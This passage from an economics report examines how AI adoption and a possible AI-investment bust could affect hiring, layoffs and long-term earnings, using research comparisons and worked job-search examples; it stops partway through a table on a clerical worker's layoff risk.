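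Earnings records for people in work also don't cover what happened to people an employer never hired, and not being hired is the larger danger for beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard studied this separately by comparing employment trends, and found that adopting AI was not the main cause of the decline in early-career jobs in Denmark. AI could still be a smaller cause there, and it may be a larger one in countries where firms use AI differently.

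### Why the results can differ without contradiction

Suppose firms that adopt AI hire 100 fewer junior coders. Of the 100 people they would have hired, 40 become coders at smaller firms, 50 find other office jobs, and 10 remain unemployed. The adopting firms then employ 100 fewer people, the country has 60 fewer coders, and total employment is 10 lower. The pay of people who already had jobs may not change. Studies of the firms, the occupation, the country and existing workers would report very different results, and all could be right.

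AI can also reduce employment at firms that don't adopt it. If it helps adopters take customers from rivals, the adopters may keep hiring while the rivals cut jobs. Comparing the two groups would then make AI look good for employment, even if total employment had fallen.

Some of the gap between estimates disappears when we put them in the same units. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample hired about a quarter of their technical staff each year, so cutting hiring by 29 per cent for a year would leave them with about 7.5 per cent fewer technical workers. If firms employing half of all coders did this, and nobody they turned away found coding work elsewhere, the country would have just under 4 per cent fewer coders after a year. Crane and Soto estimate a shortfall of about 3 per cent a year. The figures are too uncertain for the match to prove much, but a large fall in hiring at adopting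 firms is compatible with a modest national shortfall.

Likewise, a large fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, like the one in the Stanford payroll data, may not show up in the average earnings of all Danish workers, because most of them are older and already employed. The real disagreement is over how much of young people's difficulty AI causes. Raymond and Dillon's design removes the most shocks, and it provides evidence that AI affects beginners who would have spent most of their time coding. Nobody has an equally strong test for young people in customer service, finance or administration.

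| Design | What it compares | Shocks it removes | Shocks it leaves in | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-mix control (Crane and Soto) | Coders with other staff in their industries | Those that change all jobs in an industry by the same proportion | Those that hit coders harder, such as cancelled products or the tax rule | Coder employment grew about 3 points a year more slowly after ChatGPT |
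| Within-sector comparison (Wang and colleagues) | Advertisements for similar jobs over time | Those that affect a whole sector equally | Those that change the mix of jobs within a sector | Employers shifted hiring towards less exposed jobs and redesigned others |
| Firm-time controls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Exposed and less exposed jobs in the same firm and month | Those that affect a whole firm equally | Those that hit some of a firm's jobs harder | Young workers lost ground in exposed jobs, but the precision depends on which firms the sample includes |
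| Exposed firms and occupations in the UK (Klein Teeselink) | Highly exposed firms and occupations with less exposed ones | Those that affect all firms or occupations equally | Those that hit exposed firms or occupations harder | Exposed firms cut jobs, mostly junior ones |
| Staggered contract reviews (Raymond and Dillon) | Firms that have reached a software review with firms still waiting | Those unrelated to review dates, including interest rates and the tax rule | Anything else that changes at a firm's review | Technical hiring fell by 7.6 per cent after a year, mainly in junior coding jobs |
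| Worker records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Danish workers and workplaces that use chatbots with those that don't | Those that affect users and non-users equally | Those linked to the choice to use AI | Little or no effect on earnings and hours |

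## When AI investment is the cause of the boom or the bust

All these research designs treat the business cycle as independent of AI. That was reasonable for 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates because of inflation, but it may not be for the next recession. Technology companies now spend so much on AI that suddenly stopping could cause a downturn, and software workers could then lose jobs to the downturn and to AI at the same time.

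### How AI spending raises output and employment

By late 2026 American companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or roughly 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate the effect of this spending.

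Furman counted only the spending above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Most of it pays for imported chips and other equipment, which create work abroad. He assumes that imports take 75 per cent of the money, so the direct effect on American output is

1.3 × 0.25 = about 0.3 per cent of GDP

The full model gives much the same figure. Rising share prices add about as much again, because shareholders tend to spend more when their shares rise. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Together, the construction and share boom have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or about 500,000 people.

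Most of those people probably don't work in technology. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compared American areas where residents own a lot of shares with those where they own few. It estimated that each extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year. When share prices rose, employment grew in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in those that sell to the rest of the country. The AI boom may therefore be creating jobs in local businesses while AI makes it harder for junior programmers to find work.

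Other estimates of the boom's effect are larger. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* puts the combined contribution of AI investment and share wealth at over a percentage point of GDP growth. That is a growth rate, whereas Furman's 0.6 per cent is the total gain since the extra spending began in mid-2024, so the gap between the two estimates is larger than the difference between the numbers.

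AI spending can also reduce investment elsewhere. Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* that AI companies' demand for capital raises the cost of finance for everyone else. Furman's figures are consistent with this argument. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, though tariffs and empty offices may explain some of the fall.

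### How a fall in AI shares would reach jobs

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections made investors fear that data-centre construction would slow. The fall left the index nearly 12 per cent below the record it had set a month earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

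The $2.5 trillion in the headline is the one-day loss for the Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest companies. If people cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a lasting loss of that size would reduce spending by $80 billion a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of GDP. That estimate is too high because foreigners own some of the shares. Prices fell again later in the month and then partly recovered.

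Share prices would have to fall much further to cause a recession through household spending alone, and economists disagree about how much further. In Furman's model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second if the data-centre boom ended and the AI share gains vanished. *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, an Economist article in The Nightly, uses a rule of thumb to estimate that a fall comparable to the one after 2000 would lead households to cut spending by 1.6 per cent of GDP, enough to cause a recession. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, also project substantial cuts in spending if the S&P 500 falls by 25, 35 or 50 per cent.

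The estimates differ partly because they describe different events. Furman removes only the gains due to AI, and he lets the Federal Reserve respond by changing interest rates. His model is roughly symmetric, so a bust is a boom in reverse, but faster. It probably understates the harm from a bust, which can bankrupt many more lenders than a boom does.

#### Borrowing and venture funding

Debt matters more now because AI companies have started to spend more than they earn. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. This spending should pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The companies increasingly pay for data centres through leases, joint ventures and private loans.

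In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimates that the largest technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

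Signs of strain appeared in the autumn. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, rose to a record, The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported. Higher interest rates were already making it hard for smaller firms to raise money, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). But the Bank of England found that the damage had not spread far beyond AI shares.

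Lower share prices would also discourage venture capitalists, who make their money by selling successful start-ups. In the earlier example, where success was worth $100 million, investors needed at least a 13 per cent chance that the start-up would get through its first stage. If success is worth only $60 million and the costs stay the same, they need

4 / (0.4 × 60 − 10) = 29 per cent

Start-ups with a chance between 13 and 29 per cent would lose their funding, and the developers they would have hired would have to look elsewhere. Larger software firms would probably cut hiring too, because they also depend on income that is years away.

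#### Why the tools would stay in use

A bust would stop many AI companies from building, but employers would keep the AI they already had. Training a model is expensive, but running it afterwards costs much less. Anyone can keep running a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download, even if its developer goes bankrupt. If a data-centre owner fails, someone else can buy the site cheaply and charge less for computing.

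AI prices could also rise. If investors have been covering the losses of companies that sell AI below cost, those companies will have to charge more once the money runs out. Higher prices would slow adoption at firms that rely on the most expensive models. They would do less to protect jobs made up of simpler tasks, because cheaper models can already do a lot of that work.

### What forecasters expect in 2027

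*The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reports a warning from Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, that the next recession will be deeper and more painful. Pearce points to the debt behind AI spending and to weaker hiring by small firms. Like Goldman Sachs, he also thinks that employers have barely begun to reorganise around AI and will make most of those changes in a downturn. Large deficits and rising interest payments would leave the government less room to support the economy.

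This forecast is about how bad the next recession will be, not when it will start. Pearce expects strong growth in 2027, above the consensus forecast of 2.2 per cent. The evidence on small firms is mixed. In Oxford Economics' data, existing small firms contribute a falling share of new jobs, but in ADP's October figures, small businesses added 28,000 jobs and large employers 24,000.

The usual recession indicators are low, but they could miss risks from AI investment. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4 per cent. It bases that estimate on the gap between long-term and short-term government borrowing costs, which doesn't directly account for AI debt. Another indicator, the Sahm rule, signals a recession when average unemployment over three months rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It stood at zero in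 October, but because it measures only unemployment, it would not reflect a fall in share prices that had not yet led to job losses.

AI investment is hard to forecast. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues estimate that data-centre investment in 2027 could be anywhere from $360 billion to $930 billion, depending on how many new projects developers plan. A recession in 2027 is unlikely on most forecasts, but those forecasts depend on companies continuing to build data centres.

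### The technology bust of 2000 to 2002

The closest precedent is the collapse of internet and telecoms shares that began in 2000. Computer systems design lost about one in eight of its jobs between 2001 and 2003. Employers of all kinds announced more than 181,000 job cuts in November 2001, according to Real Estate In-Depth's *November Job Cuts Worst Since 2022*.

Output fell only slightly in the recession of 2001, but the United States kept losing jobs until the summer of 2003. By Jaimovich and Siu's figures, total employment relative to population took 55 months to return to its level at the end of the recession. Pearce notes that unemployment did not return to its 2000 low until 2018, but that makes the bust look worse than it was, because the Great Recession came in between.

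Before the bust, telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and the cable stayed in the ground when many of those companies failed. The cheap capacity later helped firms sell software and entertainment over the internet. Amazon also survived the bust, and in 2006 it began renting out the computers that many start-ups would use.

An AI bust would leave behind fewer lasting assets than the telecom bust did. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which two-thirds is computing equipment and one-third is buildings and power. Better chips may make today's chips obsolete within a few years, whereas fibre-optic cable can last for decades. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer if there were still demand for data centres in those places.

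The difference matters even more for programmers. Cheap internet capacity made their work more useful by giving them more customers to write software for. An AI bust would also leave behind cheap computing, along with models that can write the software. A programmer laid off in 2002 could reasonably expect the industry to need similar skills when it recovered. After an AI bust, employers might need fewer programmers for the same work.

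#### How this differed from 2008

The losses after 2000 fell mainly on shareholders, who became poorer but did not have to repay anyone. The losses in 2008 fell on banks that had lent against houses, so even healthy firms outside housing found it hard to borrow. The two recessions also hurt different workers. Programmers did badly after 2000, while job losses in the Great Recession were heaviest in routine work.

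An AI bust would probably start like the dot-com bust of 2000, with falling technology shares. It would become like the 2008 financial crisis only if lenders took large losses, which becomes more likely as companies borrow more to build data centres. AI-related bonds from the largest technology companies make up about 8 per cent of the bonds that financially strong companies are issuing in 2026, so a general credit crunch is far from certain.

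The Federal Reserve cut interest rates after both earlier crashes. *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?*, an NBER research summary, reports that since 1994 a 10 per cent fall in share prices has predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points. The Federal Reserve might be slower to cut this time, because inflation was close to 4 per cent in late 2026 and it had just raised its rate.

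### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers were attributing a growing number of layoffs to AI even before any bust. The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce by the reason each employer gives, and has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

| Announced job cuts | January to November 2025 | January to November 2026 |
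|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 5 per cent | 21 per cent |

The overall totals are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The 2025 figure for AI is from BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025), and the 2026 figure is from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

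These cuts have been announced but not necessarily made, and some of the jobs will last for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20 to 30 per cent of its product-supply workforce by 2030. The AI total is about 13,000 jobs a month, less than 1 per cent of the 1.6 million people American employers lay off each month. It also leaves out people whom employers decided not to hire, although the evidence of AI's effect is strongest in hiring.

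The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than sixteen times as many as in October. A few large announcements probably explain most of the increase, rather than a sudden improvement in AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790.

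#### Cutting payroll to pay for computing

AI can cause a layoff even if it does none of the laid-off person's work. Suppose a software company's AI bill rises by $2 million a year and its owners won't accept lower profits. The company could cover the increase by laying off ten people who cost $200,000 each. They might be recruiters or event organisers whose work hasn't changed.

Technology companies that are spending more than they earn could plausibly be cutting jobs to fund AI investment, but the savings can't pay for much of the buildout. The technology industry announced 178,450 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. If each cut saves $200,000 a year, the total would be about $36 billion a year, less than 5 per cent of what the five largest companies alone are spending. The savings would matter more to a smaller firm that rents its computing, and they might help a large firm reassure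 its shareholders.

Challenger's figures can't show how common such cuts are, because employers can cite AI as the reason both when they replace staff with it and when they lay off staff to pay for it.

#### Blaming AI for something else

An employer may also name AI as the reason for job cuts when the real cause is weak sales or earlier overhiring. Investors would rather hear that a company is automating than that it is losing customers. In November 2025 Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that some industries were still correcting their pandemic hiring (Bloomberg, *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years*, 2025).

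Employers could have attributed to AI job cuts they would have made anyway. Between 2025 and 2026, cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while cuts attributed to everything else fell by about 566,000. A drop in government cuts explains roughly half of that fall, but the other half is about three times the rise in AI cuts, so this change in the stated reason could account for the whole rise. The two changes could equally be unrelated.

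*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been small and somewhat mixed, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A firm that hardly uses AI can't have replaced many people with it, though it may be cutting jobs because it expects to replace workers with AI later.

On the other side, Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, concludes that AI is making a large contribution to productivity. Brown accepts that overhiring explains the earlier job cuts in technology, but says the cuts continued after the industry began to boom. In the third quarter of 2025, the industry's output rose while its employment fell.

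That is evidence against weak sales as the explanation. It is weaker evidence that AI is doing the work, because a company that opens a data centre can sell a lot more computing with few extra staff. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent rise in productivity across the economy probably has causes older than generative AI.

The employers who cite AI have also changed. In November they included insurers and makers of consumer goods, and Challenger said they were linking AI to long-term plans for how they work (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Many of these companies had no pandemic hiring surge like Meta's to reverse. Employers still blamed market and economic conditions for a third of November's cuts, so plenty of them are willing to admit to ordinary business problems.

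One way to judge an announcement is to ask which tasks AI will take over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the data company Lightcast both want employers to name the work that will change. If an insurer says it expects software to process simple claims, outsiders can check that reason later, which they can't do if it mentions only "efficiency".

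### Why an AI-led bust would be harder to measure

Higher interest rates in 2022 hurt builders as well as software firms, so the damage was not confined to jobs exposed to AI. A bust that began with AI companies and their investors would hit software first, and researchers comparing exposed jobs with others would mistake some of that damage for AI's effect on jobs.

Suppose AI removes 4 per cent of exposed jobs whatever happens to the economy. The table shows what a researcher would find by comparing exposed jobs with other jobs in three kinds of downturn.

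| Downturn | Exposed jobs lost to the downturn | Other jobs lost to the downturn | Apparent effect of AI on exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits all jobs equally | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | −4 per cent |
| Starts with software funding | 10 per cent | 3 per cent | −11 per cent |
| Starts with household spending | 3 per cent | 8 per cent | +1 per cent |

In the second row, the researcher's estimate would be nearly three times AI's true effect. In the third, AI would seem to have created jobs. An AI-led bust could do both kinds of damage, because falling share prices also reduce spending at restaurants, and builders would lose work on data centres. Software companies might well lose funding before households cut their spending. If so, the same method would overstate AI's effect in the first year and understate it later.

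If AI shares crashed and employers used the slump to automate, the slump and the automation would affect jobs at the same time. Timing would then be less help in separating their effects than it was in 2022, when job advertisements began to fall before ChatGPT's release.

Adjusting for interest rates would also become harder to justify. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If so, some of the jobs lost to higher rates are an indirect effect of AI, and a researcher who adjusts for rates would leave those losses out of AI's measured effect. AI investment can't explain the rate rise of 2022, which came two years before the extra spending that Furman measures.

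Some comparisons would still work. A hospital's payroll clerks do work that AI can help with, but their employer doesn't depend on venture capital or technology shares. If they fared worse than the hospital's porters, the bust would be an unlikely cause. Staggered contract reviews like the ones Raymond and Dillon used would also remain informative, as long as companies had set the dates before the crash.

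## Career risk in a recession and in a boom, with worked figures

People who start work or lose a job in a recession usually earn less than they otherwise would for about ten years or more. Economists call this "scarring". Scarring long predates generative AI, so it gives an idea of how much bad timing alone can reduce earnings.

### Starting work in a recession

Economists measure scarring by comparing people who entered the job market in different states and years. If unemployment rises by five percentage points in one state and by two in another, new workers in the first state should fall further behind, while national events affect both groups. Some students put off graduating when jobs are scarce, so careful studies use the year each person would normally have graduated.

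In *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college* (2010), the economist Lisa Kahn followed white men who graduated from American colleges between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment when they graduated, their starting wages were 6 to 7 per cent lower, and their wages 15 years later were still 2.5 per cent lower, according to The American Prospect.

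Later estimates are smaller than Kahn's. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2006) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession lost about 9 per cent of their annual earnings at first and caught up after eight to ten years. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020), a survey of this research, puts the typical initial loss for graduates at about 10 per cent when unemployment rises by four or five percentage points. That is roughly 2 per cent for each point, a third of Kahn's figure. Kahn's sample was small and covered only one group of workers, so the later figure is probably a better guide.

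Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, studied everyone who started work in the United States between 1976 and 2015, including people without degrees. They estimate that a three-point rise in unemployment costs a new worker about 60 per cent of a year's earnings in total. A rough calculation shows where that comes from. Each point reduces first-year earnings by 3.8 per cent, so three points reduce them by 11.4 per cent. If the loss then shrinks in equal steps and disappears after ten years, it adds up to

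11.4 × 5.5 = 63 per cent of a year's earnings

Graduates lose less than this. A 2020 article from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the initial loss in a moderate recession at about 6 per cent for people with college degrees and up to 15 per cent for people who did not finish high school. By the same calculation, graduates lose about a third of a year's earnings in total.

Degree subject matters too. In American data, graduates in high-earning subjects did much better in recessions than other graduates. In Canada, graduates whose college and subject predicted high pay recovered quickly, while some of those with low predicted pay never did. Computing has usually led to well-paid work, so past recessions would suggest that its graduates are fairly safe, but their advantage depended on employers wanting junior programmers, and AI may have changed that.

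Researchers disagree about whether scarring has become worse. Equitable Growth's *Are the advantages of a college degree declining?* reports a study by Altonji, Kahn and Speer that found the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009 hurt new graduates more than earlier recessions had. Von Wachter, citing his work with Schwandt, thinks the effects are similar across recessions.

### Moving up to better-paying employers

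Von Wachter reports that people who graduate in a recession are as likely to be employed as other graduates after four or five years, and that lower wages account for most of their lost earnings after that. Many of them started at smaller, lower-paying firms and needed time to move to better ones.

Such moves are common early in a career. The average American has about seven employers in the first ten years of work, and wages rise by about 60 per cent over that time. Economists call moving from worse-paying firms to better-paying ones climbing the job ladder, and it depends on the better-paying firms having vacancies.

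*Cyclical Job Ladders by Firm Size and Firm Wage* (Haltiwanger, Hyatt and colleagues, 2018) reports that net movement to higher-paying firms fell to zero in the Great Recession. *The impact of business cycles on job mobility* (Wile, 2017) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. In expansions, 1.21 per cent of workers at low-wage firms moved up each quarter, compared with 0.19 per cent in the Great Recession. Over 18 months, that is about 7 workers in 100 during an expansion and 1 in 100 during the recession.

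In *Who Moves Up the Job Ladder?*, Haltiwanger, Hyatt and McEntarfer (2017) found that young people and people without degrees benefit most from these moves in a boom. In a recession, the same groups are the most likely to end up out of work, especially if they work for less productive firms. Graduates are less likely to work for such firms, but those who do are less likely to leave.

The job ladder helps explain why young workers lost the most in the Great Recession. Rinz (2019), in *Did Timing Matter*, followed workers of different ages for ten years after the recession began and found that younger workers lost up to 13 per cent of their earnings. They got back into work sooner than older workers but were less likely to work for high-paying employers.

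Past generations of recession graduates recovered because better firms eventually started hiring again. The Canadian graduates changed jobs more often than usual and reached employers of normal quality after about five years. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior and mid-level openings, the next generation to graduate in a recession may recover more slowly, and the estimates above would be too low.

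### Losing a job in a recession

When unemployment rises, experienced workers who keep their jobs lose less than new ones, but a layoff can cost them far more. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare the earnings of men who lost their jobs in large layoffs with those of similar men who kept theirs. The men who were laid off were aged 50 or younger, had worked for the same firm for at least three years, and lost their jobs when a firm with at least 50 staff cut its workforce by 30 per cent or more.

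In the first year, men who lost their jobs in an expansion earned 25 per cent less than before, relative to the comparison group, while those who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 per cent less. Ten to twenty years later, the expansion group was still about 10 per cent behind and the recession group 15 to 20 per cent behind. The table shows the total loss over 20 years, with later losses discounted at 5 per cent a year.

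| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of previous pay |
|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | 1.1 |
| 5 to 5.9 per cent | 1.6 |
| 6 to 6.9 per cent | 1.6 |
| 7 to 7.9 per cent | 2.1 |
| 8 per cent or more | 2.8 |

A layoff at November 2026's unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent would fall in the first row. In a recession like that of 2008, the same layoff would fall in the last row and cost more than two and a half times as much.

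Davis and von Wachter deliberately studied the more serious job losses, so these figures don't apply to every layoff. They point out that many people who lose a job suffer little financial harm. Their comparison group also leaves out people who left their firms for other reasons, and including them would reduce the estimated losses by about a quarter.

### Joining the technology sector during a boom

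A boom makes it easier to get a first job, but the skills learned in that job may lose value. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) follows skilled French workers who started in information and communication technology between 1998 and 2001. The sector's share of new skilled workers rose from 17 to 31 per cent during the boom, then fell to 19 per cent.

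These workers started on wages 5 per cent higher than those of similar people who began in other sectors at the same time. By 2015 they earned 6 per cent less. Over their first 15 years at work, they earned about €18,000 less in total. Wage growth was slower among the highest earners as well as the lowest, so the loss was not confined to a few people at failed start-ups.

People who joined the sector between 1994 and 1996, before anyone had reason to chase the boom, also ended up 6 per cent behind, so an influx of weaker candidates during the boom is unlikely to explain the relative decline. Low demand for technology workers after the bust is also an unlikely explanation, because people who joined between 2003 and 2005 soon caught up with workers in other sectors. Layoffs explain very little, since almost all of the decline happened while people stayed in the same job.

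Hombert and Matray conclude that the workers' skills went out of date. Workers in technical jobs fell behind, but managers and business staff in the same sector did not. The loss was larger at firms with a higher share of technical staff. The newest version, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), reaches the same conclusion and adds that investors had put disproportionate amounts of money into the firms whose workers' productivity later fell most.

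AI could make programming skills go out of date even faster, so a high starting salary in an AI boom may be a poor guide to pay 15 years later. Hombert and Matray compared different sectors in the same years, so their results don't show that it is better to start in a slump. Their results also come from one boom in one country, and people who joined software firms in the 2010s may do better.

### A simple model of looking for work

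The calculations below use invented figures to show how AI and the economy can combine. They are not forecasts. Suppose a job seeker normally has a 15 per cent chance of finding a job each month. If that chance never changes, the average wait is

1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7 months

Now suppose AI cuts hiring by 20 per cent and a recession cuts it by 30 per cent. If each cut applies to whatever hiring the other has left, the monthly chance is

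15 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 8.4 per cent

| Situation | Monthly chance | Average wait | Still looking after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal economy, no AI | 15 per cent | 6.7 months | 14 per cent |
| AI only | 12 per cent | 8.3 months | 22 per cent |
| Recession only | 10.5 per cent | 9.5 months | 26 per cent |
| AI and recession | 8.4 per cent | 11.9 months | 35 per cent |
| AI and recession, with AI's cut rising to 35 per cent | 6.8 per cent | 14.7 months | 43 per cent |
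| Boom, no AI | 18.8 per cent | 5.3 months | 8 per cent |
| Boom and AI | 15 per cent | 6.7 months | 14 per cent |

AI alone adds 1.7 months to the average wait, and the recession alone adds 2.9 months. Together they add 5.2 months, more than the sum of the two, because a given cut in hiring adds more time to a wait that is already long. This happens even though the recession has not changed AI's effect on hiring. If firms also use the recession to automate, as they may when business is slow, the extra wait rises to 8 months.

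A boom that raises hiring by 25 per cent cancels AI's effect on the job seeker's wait. She still waits 6.7 months, so neither she nor anyone looking at the average would notice it. Without AI, the boom would have cut her wait to 5.3 months. When the boom ends, later job seekers will have a 12 per cent chance each month instead of 15 per cent, and people may blame the slowdown for the whole drop.

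The model also shows that one person's search can prove little. In *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026), Irene Chang, an engineering graduate, said she had sent about 450 applications since the previous September and had about 19 interviews but no offers. She had been searching for 11 months, and was still finishing her degree for several of them. In the model, one in six people would still be looking after 11 months in a normal economy without AI.

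#### How the model compares with 2009 and 2026

In mid-2009 the official hiring rate was about 2.8 per cent a month, 18 per cent lower than the 3.4 per cent of October 2026. By that comparison, a 30 per cent cut looks too pessimistic, but the hiring rate doesn't measure how many people are competing for the jobs.

Employers hired 5.365 million people in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). About 7 million people were unemployed, so there were 77 hires for every 100 unemployed people. In mid-2009 there were about 3.7 million hires a month and nearly 15 million unemployed people, or about 25 hires for every 100, two-thirds fewer than in October 2026.

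The true fall in a job seeker's chances is between 18 per cent and two-thirds. Many jobs go to people who already have one, and fewer of them try to move in a recession, which leaves more openings for the unemployed. A recession like that of 2008 could still easily halve unemployed people's chances. Adding AI's 20 per cent cut would bring the average wait for a job in the model to nearly 17 months.

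### A new graduate who wants to be a developer

A new graduate has no job to lose, so hiring matters far more to her than layoffs. She may also take a different kind of job while she looks for a developer post. Suppose that each month she normally has a 15 per cent chance of a developer offer and a 10 per cent chance of an offer for another office job, and that she accepts whichever comes first. For simplicity, suppose also that AI reduces only the developer offers and that she never gets both offers in the same month.

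| Situation | Average wait for any job | Chance of becoming a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal economy, no AI | 4.0 months | 60 per cent |
| AI only | 4.5 months | 55 per cent |
| Recession only | 5.7 months | 60 per cent |
| AI and recession | 6.5 months | 55 per cent |
| AI and recession, with AI's cut rising to 35 per cent | 7.2 months | 49 per cent |

The recession makes her wait longer for work but doesn't change which career she is likely to enter, because it reduces both kinds of offer equally. AI lengthens her wait by less than the recession does, but it makes her less likely to become a developer. If a general boom raised all office hiring by a quarter, she would find work in 3.6 months, but her chance of becoming a developer would still be 55 per cent.

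Her chances therefore depend most on how much we assume AI cuts junior hiring. The Copilot study put the cut at about 40 per cent for junior software engineers, though the true effect could be zero. Gaines reports a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the payments company Ramp and Revelio Labs, in which the number of entry-level staff at the firms that spent most on AI grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it. Growing firms may simply buy more AI, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs. In a recession, a 40 per cent cut would reduce her chance of becoming a developer from 60 per cent to 47.

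If she takes the other office job, her long-term loss depends on whether she can change career later. Most people who graduated in past recessions partly recovered by moving to better employers. But von Wachter reviews evidence that Stanford business graduates who missed out on investment banking in a recession, and PhD economists who missed out on university posts, were less likely to enter those careers later. Nobody yet knows which pattern programmers will follow once AI can do much of a beginner's work.

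### A developer in mid-career

A developer who already has a job faces a different calculation:

expected loss over a year = chance of a layoff × loss if it happens

In the spring of 2009 the official layoff rate was about 2 per cent a month, roughly twice the rate in October 2026. Davis and von Wachter used a broader measure of layoffs and found that the quarterly rate rose by about two percentage points between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009.

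Employers usually lay off newer staff first, so a developer with several years at a firm faces less risk than these averages. Suppose his chance of a serious layoff is 2 per cent a year in 2026 and would be 4 per cent in a recession like that of 2008. For men aged 31 to 40, Davis and von Wachter put the average loss from such a layoff at 1.0 year of pay in an expansion and 2.2 years in a recession.

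- In an expansion, his expected loss is 2 per cent × 1.0 = 0.02 years of pay, or about $3,000 on a salary of $150,000.
- In a recession, it is 4 per cent × 2.2 = 0.088 years of pay, or about $13,200.

The recession therefore more than quadruples his risk, although his chance of keeping his job falls only from 98 to 96 per cent. The 4 per cent is a guess, but historical data give some idea of the plausible range. Among the men Davis and von Wachter studied, the share losing a job in a mass layoff rose from 1.9 per cent in 1980 to 5.0 per cent in 1983.

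The loss after a layoff is much harder to predict. The 2.2-year figure comes from a period when employers somewhere usually still wanted a man's skills once the economy recovered. The developer could lose considerably more if AI takes over much of his work while he is unemployed, or less if employers value experienced people who can direct AI and check its code. The Copilot study's results for experienced software engineers are mildly reassuring, but newer tools can do more of their work.

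A boom helps him mainly by making it easier to change jobs. It also gives him a chance to learn newer skills while employers are competing for staff. Hombert and Matray's results suggest that learning them is worthwhile even when pay is rising, because the French workers' skills lost value while they were still in their jobs.

### An experienced clerical worker

The worker in this example is a 45-year-old woman who processes insurance claims for $45,000 a year. The older evidence fits her best because employers have cut clerical jobs in every American recession since 1990. Davis and von Wachter estimate that women aged 21 to 50 lost 1.3 years of pay after a mass layoff in an expansion and 3.3 years in a recession. The layoff probabilities in the table are invented.

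| Situation | Chance of a layoff in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy economy | 3 per cent | 1.3 years of pay | $1,800 |
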